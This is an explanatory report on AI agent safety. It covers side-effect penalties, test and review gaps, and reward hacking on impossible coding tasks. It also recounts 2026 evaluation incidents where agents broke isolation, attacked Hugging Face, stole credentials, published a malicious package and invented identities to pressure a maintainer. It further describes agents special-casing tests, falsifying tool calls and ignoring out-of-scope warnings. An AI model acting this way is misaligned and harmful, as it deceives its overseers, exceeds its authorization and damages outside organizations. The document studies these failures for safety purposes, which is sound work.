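| Desired behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, learning | AUP, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't trap a crate in a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
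| Don't bump into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't disable the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back in danger | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Don't block a moving pallet | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The auxiliary goals were random, and five of them were enough to produce careful behaviour. This suggests that very different goals tend to depend on the same conditions, so an agent that protects a few of them often protects the one its designers wanted. The comparison is weaker evidence about which measure is better, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. Counting gains matters for the off-switch because an agent that avoids being shut down can reach more states, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that.

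### A side-effect penalty is also a proxy

Training an agent to limit the number of lost possibilities can make it behave badly. Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to show this. They scored the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 and mostly left the dish alone on its way to a goal. With a relative reachability or AUP penalty measured against the starting state, the agent scored 0. It took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because eating it is irreversible.

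In the second, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without a penalty, it scored 0.98. Some penalties compared the result with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, in which case the vase breaks. Under one such penalty, a version of relative reachability that also counts the steps needed to reach each state, the agent collected its reward, put the vase back on the belt and scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting". An office agent with the same incentive might recover a deleted customer record when asked and then delete it again, because the record would still be missing if the agent had never acted.

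In both worlds, a badly chosen baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. A "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removed both problems. But these results make the penalties look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers tuned each penalty's strength for the best score on the designers' true objective, which the agent couldn't see. Developers who could measure that objective in a real system would have little need for a penalty.

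The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, nothing has changed a minute later and the job can still be cancelled. This is why the learning version of AUP failed the off-switch test. In a simplified version of that test, disabling the switch early brings a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it on the next. Comparing with actual shutdown instead gives a penalty of 250 at the experiments' settings. The remedy is to project what follows from acting and from waiting, with the agent doing nothing afterwards, but that requires a model of what will happen.

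Even a good projection of what would happen if the agent did nothing is a poor baseline when doing nothing is unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no loss, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of continuing along the road would fix this example, but they found it hard to define such a baseline for tasks in general.

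Many small steps can also add up to a permanent loss. In the box example, the stepwise penalties for pushing the box to the wall and then into the corner are 0.67 and 0.22, which add up to the full 0.89. That works because the agent knows every state it could reach. If a company keeps three copies of its data and an agent deletes them one at a time, the first two deletions are reversible, because someone can make a new copy from what remains, but the third is not. A rule that classes "delete a copy" as reversible without checking what is left will allow all three. Scoring the whole sequence doesn't necessarily help. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rates a sequence of tool calls by its least reversible step, so ten steps that each lose a little get the same score as one.

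### What followed for language-model agents

The exact form of relative reachability compares every state with every other. The three-by-three room alone has 5,184 pairs, and nobody could list all the states of a company's computer systems. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three limits of AUP: it requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to set λ, and it doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur.

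Language-model agents still have the problem these penalties were meant to solve. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Agents took an unauthorized action with side effects in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. The rate also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed the requested work about equally often, so comparing their completion scores would not have revealed which were safer.

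One response is to penalize specific harmful steps during training instead of measuring lost possibilities in general. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for the outcome and penalizes it for breaking rules such as "read before you mutate" (look at data before changing it). On simple system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained this way kept a high success rate and almost never broke the rules, while agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke the rules. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. The small model tested there rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether a capable agent would stay useful under it. The method also needs someone to write the rules in advance, which the earlier researchers had hoped to avoid.

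Overman and Bayati kept the form of the AUP penalty but replaced its auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Its weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one. With a target of 1% harmful outcomes, one harmful action raises the weight 99 times as much as one harmless action lowers it. In tests on code editing and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target. But the target is a long-run average, and the system becomes more cautious only after it has observed harm. That may be acceptable for bad edits that someone can revert, but not for deleting the only copy of a database.

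## What do tests catch before an agent acts, and what do they miss?

People have to catch errors in an irreversible action before it takes effect. Developers usually test the agent's work first on invented examples, in a preview or on a copy of the real system. Each method shows only part of what the work will do.

### Unit tests, hidden tests, dry runs and rehearsals

Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes customer accounts nobody has used for two years. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A developer might give the script three invented accounts, only one of them unused for more than two years, and check that it selects only that one. Unit tests usually run in seconds, but they cover only the inputs someone thought of. This test wouldn't show what the script does with an account that has no recorded login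 date.

Hidden tests work the same way, except that the agent can't read them. An agent that can read a test can write code that returns the expected answer for that one input and is wrong for others. Hiding the tests makes this much harder, but it often also deprives the agent of details that the written request leaves out.

In a dry run, a program lists the changes it would make without making them. If the developer expects the script to delete about 40 accounts and the list has 4,000, something is wrong. A dry run would also have helped with the deleted branches, since the list would have included branches on the shared server. But the list covers only the program's own changes. It wouldn't show that a separate billing system erases a customer's invoices whenever an account disappears. The data can also change between the dry run and the real run.

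Many coding agents have a "plan mode". *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes it as a mode in which the agent can inspect a project and propose changes but not make them. The plan is weaker evidence than a dry run, because the agent writes it and may later run commands that don't match it.

The most realistic option is a rehearsal, in which the agent runs its commands where they can do no harm. This could be a sandbox, which is isolated from real systems, or a staging copy, which duplicates a working system with similar data and settings. Running the script on a staging copy could reveal the missing invoices, as long as the copy includes the billing system. But if the copy holds only a thousand customers, the rehearsal might not reveal that deleting accounts from a database of ten million blocks all other work for an hour.

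Rehearsals can also understate how much damage an action could do. Gui gave models hard programming tasks in a read-only sandbox with no network, and nearly all of them searched for an existing answer instead of working one out. The searches could reach only the sandbox's own files. Gui points out that on a developer's computer, the same commands would reach the home directory, other projects and login credentials. A rehearsal is also safe only if the sandbox keeps the agent isolated, and sometimes it doesn't.

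### Why side effects go unrecorded

A test can catch an error only if the error changes something the test checks. If a test only counts the remaining accounts, a script that deletes the right 40 accounts would pass, and so would a version that also deletes the only backup.

Developers can log an agent's actions as well as its test results. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran coding agents in sandboxes without a network connection, copied each agent's files after it had stopped, and ran hidden tests on the copy. Software outside the sandbox logged every tool call and counted attempts to use the network. In 5 of the 202 runs where the agent solved its task honestly, it also tried to reach the network. The tests correctly passed the code because it worked, but they did not show these attempts.

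Outside a sandbox, such attempts can succeed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from its employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples was uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. An upload doesn't change the program the agent is working on, so the program's tests would still pass.

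Tests can miss faults in the code too. In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) built a small software project with four conventions. One required code to read the current time only through the project's clock module, so that developers could freeze the clock during tests. Without added guidance, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 361 attempts at new tasks involving these conventions. In 341 of them, its code passed the tests but broke the convention. The project's contribution guide stated the conventions, but the agent opened it in only 0.5% of attempts. Giampieri designed the project so that the model would often break its conventions, so such failures probably make up a much smaller share elsewhere.

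### Do maintainers accept code that passes its tests?

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the same gap in real projects in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software. For each problem, the agent gets a copy of a project and a description of what to fix, and automated tests check whether its change works. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the set, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one (add it to the project's main code).

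The agents ran on five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, though some may have guessed from the style. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers' judgments vary, so even good work won't have a 100% acceptance rate. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

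METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The adjusted scores from maintainers' reviews were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code in the project or not fixing the original problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did. The 24-point gap shows how often changes passed the tests but didn't meet the maintainers' broader standard for approval. It isn't the rate at which tests miss harmful changes, because badly written code can still work.

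The agents had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable changes. The reviews were also less realistic because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks and METR told them that the changes had passed tests.

The three projects supply only 95 of the 500 problems, and the newest model in the study is from 2025. It is also unclear whether the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' scores is growing. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

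### What agents do when only wrong code can pass

A change that passes the tests but fails review may be an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests by giving them tasks that no agent can pass honestly. The tasks come from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming exercises, but a language model altered the tests to contradict the written task. In one exercise, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3.

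In a "one-off" task, one expected answer in the tests is changed. In a "conflicting" task, an added test and an existing test require different answers for the same input. The researchers told agents to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, so any pass shows that the agent broke the instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also removed any altered test that could pass with the original correct fix or with unchanged code.

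GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks by cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter exercises, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others added a special case to their code that returned the expected wrong answer.

How often agents cheated depended heavily on their access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer edit them but could still write special cases into their code to pass them. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, possible problems. Letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting ones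 from 33% to 38%.

Results for 2026 models vary widely. Ghosh ran three Claude models on the altered LiveCodeBench exercises. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions. They also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 after the main experiment.

| Model | Cheating rate, Ghosh | Cheating rate, Ozer and Nti |
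|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 69% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | not tested | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in about a fifth of the runs in Ghosh's study and in none in the other, so a cheating rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model. All of Sonnet's cheating was on one-off tasks, where its rate was 43%. It never passed a conflicting task, which a single special case can't satisfy.

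Small changes to an agent's instructions can greatly reduce cheating on tests. When Ghosh added a sentence telling Sonnet not to write special cases for tests, it cheated on 1 of 60 tasks, down from 22. Ozer and Nti told agents that if a test contradicted the specification, they should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict. With those instructions, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs.

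Wording can also encourage cheating. In Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a statement that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a team set-up without that statement, 4 of 68 agents cheated before any teammate had submitted work. One missed cheat can also lead to more. Once the team's shared record listed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

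People can correct a special case more easily if the agent tells them about it. In Ghosh's study, the agents named the special case in their final reports in all 55 runs with a cheat, but only because Ghosh had asked for a report. Sonnet and Opus didn't mention it while working in any of their 52 cheating runs. Asking for a report doesn't always work, though. Every agent in Ozer and Nti's study had to submit one, and Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120.

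Agents cheat on more than altered programming tests. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, including mathematical research and office work, found cheating common among current agents. But the rates for impossible tasks don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because they can usually pass ordinary tests honestly, and the rate also depends on how many of those tests are wrong.

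### Tests that reject good work

Audits of widely used benchmarks suggest that wrong tests are fairly common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the full set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

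Many of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict. These tests required a particular implementation that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete work pass. The engineers gave weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because only 70% were sound. Some of these passes may have come from weak tests, or from models guessing or remembering details that the task left out.

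In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, since models failed them less often. METR's maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change for only one of them. But METR hadn't chosen these changes at random either.

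A test that rejects correct code wastes time and, like an impossible task, lets the agent pass only by changing the code in a way the user didn't ask for. One remedy is to let the agent stop and flag the faulty task for a person. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

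### Testing a check with known cases

A developer can estimate a check's miss rate and false-alarm rate by planting cases already known to be harmful or harmless. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the miss rate, because nobody knows which of the accepted changes were bad.

Giampieri's experiment included a test of this kind, a tool called Cortex that decides which written instructions a coding agent should keep. Cortex runs the agent several times on saved tasks, with and without a new instruction, in disposable copies of the project. It keeps the instruction only if the agent does better overall and no single task gets noticeably worse. Giampieri submitted 29 instructions: 20 placebos (plausible advice unrelated to the project's conventions), 5 harmful instructions that contradicted the conventions, and 4 good ones.

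| Instructions | Kept | 95% interval for the share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 placebos | 0 | 0% to 17% |
| 5 harmful | 0 | 0% to 52% |
| 4 good | 2 | 7% to 93% |

Giampieri reports the 17% limit, and the same statistical method gives the other intervals. With only five harmful cases, a check that misses half of all harmful instructions would have about a 3% chance of stopping all five. The results for the good instructions fit almost any false-alarm rate.

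The evidence about harm is even weaker than it looks from these intervals. The agent never opened two of the harmful instructions, and Cortex rejected them because they were unused. The other three reached the agent, but Cortex tried them on tasks that the agent mostly failed even without them, so they could do little harm. One of them made the agent fail a task it had passed without the instruction, but Cortex still reached no verdict because no task in that trial had shown room for improvement. Giampieri concludes that the experiment did not test whether Cortex can recognize harm.

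The agent didn't open any of the placebos. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Cortex doesn't keep instructions the agent never uses, but it doesn't show that Cortex can identify useless advice the agent follows. The agent also didn't open the two good instructions that Cortex lost. Both were optional guides listed for the agent at every step, while the two that Cortex kept were tied to particular files. The difference between the good instructions and the placebos may therefore depend more on how the text reached the agent than on what it said.

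A planted harmful case should therefore reach the check and have something to damage. To test a gate on deletions, for example, a developer could set up a staging copy where a service depends on a database, have an agent request the database's deletion, and confirm that the request reached the gate. If the gate stops every planted case, about 70 cases would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 5%, and about 370 would put it at 1%. The cases would also have to differ, because a gate with a fixed rule would give the same result for 70 versions of the same deletion.

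## What happens when the test itself touches real systems?

A cybersecurity test gives an agent something to attack, so the agent can cause real damage if it reaches anything outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates AI models, each found that agents they were testing had acted against real organizations. The three cases had different causes, and only OpenAI's is a clear example of Goodhart's law.

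### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. It relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

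*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. The test runs began on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

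According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and July 13 agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public repositories, took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and used another person's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's tests read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

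### When people noticed, and what stopped it

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had crashed a shared internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

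OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were, and concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

No check at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was under way. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

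OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It made the connection on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began. An alert about separate activity in its own systems had led its staff to a store of stolen credentials. When they reported these to Hugging Face, they learned it had already replaced two while responding to the attack.

### What were the agents trying to find?

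Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model across many attempts, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. As in the tests with deliberately contradictory requirements, agents that couldn't pass honestly looked for another way to pass.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running any such inspection, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get past the inspection they expected. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, because agents hoped that records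 stored there would show how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding the scorer, not at stealing answers. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%.

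That gap is too wide to be due to sampling chance, so the main doubt is whether the labels are right. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, for their analysis, and could not rule out that it misled them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had falsified, although all the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed to its questions, and could remove confidential material from the report.

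OpenAI's report says instead that the agents were looking for solutions online. Either way, they were trying to pass without doing the task as intended. Many also recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another called the activity malicious and refused to join, but such doubts very rarely changed what agents did.

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the reward it earned made similar behaviour more likely later. During part of a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The reward was meant to reflect skill at the task, but shortcuts could earn it too, and training had reinforced them.

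### Agents that mistook real targets for simulated ones

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models did not have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided it, had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that there was no connection and that everything was a simulation. Their task was to break into another machine and find a flag.

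The three incidents involved three different models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning but continued. In two, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

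Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if it was connected to the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

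Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to act as people intend). That description fits the open connection, which was a misconfiguration. It also fits much of what the models did, because they had been falsely told that every target was simulated.

The explanation works less well for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic says the model assumed the target was still part of the challenge. But a model trained to finish tasks might also adopt whatever interpretation lets it continue, and four runs of one scenario can't show which explanation is right. Only the newest model stopped, but Anthropic is also cautious about drawing conclusions from this because the three models faced different situations.

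### Internet access by design

AISI gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to see how people might misuse them. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

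Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when staff noticed unusual data transfers. According to the AI Security Institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Incident Report*, the attempts failed and the institute knew of no resulting harm.

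The cause is harder to establish than in the other two cases. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI identified five possible contributing factors. One was that it had disabled some of the models' safeguards. It had also never told the agents explicitly what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. An agent without such limits might treat any website as a permitted tool. But a misunderstanding about what was allowed doesn't as easily explain why an agent invented people to deceive a maintainer, unless it also thought the maintainer was simulated.

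| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents broke isolation | Open by mistake | Provided on purpose |
| Agents' view of the targets | Often knew they were out of scope | Mostly believed they were simulated | Unclear |
| Scale | About 700 agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Time until discovery | 9 days | About 3 months for the earliest | About 3 days |
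| Goodhart's law? | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear |

Anthropic's rate is about one run in 23,500, and AISI's is one in 12. These rates are weak evidence of which organization's tests were more dangerous. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real system. AISI's figure would be zero by that standard, because the attempts failed. Anthropic also searched the records of many different tests, while AISI's runs all came from one or two challenges (its blog post and technical paper differ on the number).

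Each cause needs a different remedy. Removing impossible tasks from ExploitGym would give agents less reason to cheat. Closing the open connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models believed. OpenAI's research model had learned to look for unintended routes, so fixing one weakness delayed the problem by only a few days.

### Which effects could anyone reverse?

The agents destroyed little in Hugging Face's systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent had a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it decided against using it that way. But much of what the agents did could not be undone, because they mainly copied information.

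OpenAI could repair changes to its own systems. Its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised servers and database. An agent had also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the proposal was closed before the change took effect.

Replacing the stolen credentials only partly repaired the damage, because agents had already used some of them. That remedy doesn't work for the four private repositories or the private data. Hugging Face or OpenAI can delete the copies they find, but neither can prove that no other copy exists.

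The agents also took private files belonging to CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks. If the solutions to such tasks become public and later models train on them, high scores will no longer be good evidence of skill. Developers would then have to write new tasks, since they can't make the old ones secret again.

An agent's action can quickly become irreversible. The package that Mythos 5 published was up for about an hour before the registry removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The model had no prior information about the company. When an agent publishes code, the possible damage depends on who downloads it, not just on the agent's intended target.

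An owner can wipe an infected machine and change its passwords, but only after learning that something happened. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion. In AISI's case there may be little to repair because the attempts failed, though the project's maintainer can't recover any time spent dealing with invented people.

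### What the laboratories paused and changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review, and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. It said it would monitor test transcripts continuously and check outside suppliers' environments more rigorously. It also thought clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the models from using the internet at all. In a follow-up on August 31, it was still planning an independent review with METR. AISI ended its tests as soon as it declared an incident.

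OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and shut down the research model and related models over the following days. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Staff found and stopped one more version on July 29. OpenAI's August report says that high-risk tests must now run behind two independent layers of network isolation. The company is also expanding its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding, to cover training and evaluations.

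OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not check these results, some of which are preliminary. OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after it knew what had happened. Catching a known attack in old records is easier than catching a new one, so these results don't show how often the monitoring would miss future incidents.

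Under the new rules, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On June 27, responders had confirmed that agents were behaving in unintended ways but still let the run continue. Pausing by default will interrupt some harmless tests, and OpenAI doesn't say how often.

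## How well do people review an agent's actions?

Many agents ask a person for permission before running a command or changing a file. The share of harmful actions that get through then depends on how attentive that person is. In the largest published test of such prompts, people stopped fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Older research on radiologists, baggage screeners and prescribers helps explain why.

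### Why attention falls when nearly every request is harmless

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on vigilance to experiments psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. People watching for brief signals detected fewer of them the longer they watched. Later researchers proposed two explanations. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from everything else, or they may start to demand more evidence before they report one. A developer approving commands could fail in either way, by not noticing that a command deletes something or by noticing and assuming it's fine.

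People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect despite their training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies researchers have tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

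Some of this inattention is reasonable. Suppose one permission request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. A developer who read them all would spend more than eight hours for every harmful request. That is a poor use of time if the harm is a bad edit to a file that can be restored, but well worth it if a company could lose its only database. The developer often can't tell how much harm a request could do without reading it.

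Reliable software makes people less watchful too. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines using software meant to warn them of mistakes. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but when the software failed to warn them, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no such software. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable, and that both experts and novices do this. People will therefore tend to scrutinize an agent less if it is nearly always right, even when it is wrong.

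### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. In August 2026 it published an experiment that compared people to auto mode's classifier, the model that judges Claude Code's tool calls. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm.

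The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, and neither stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

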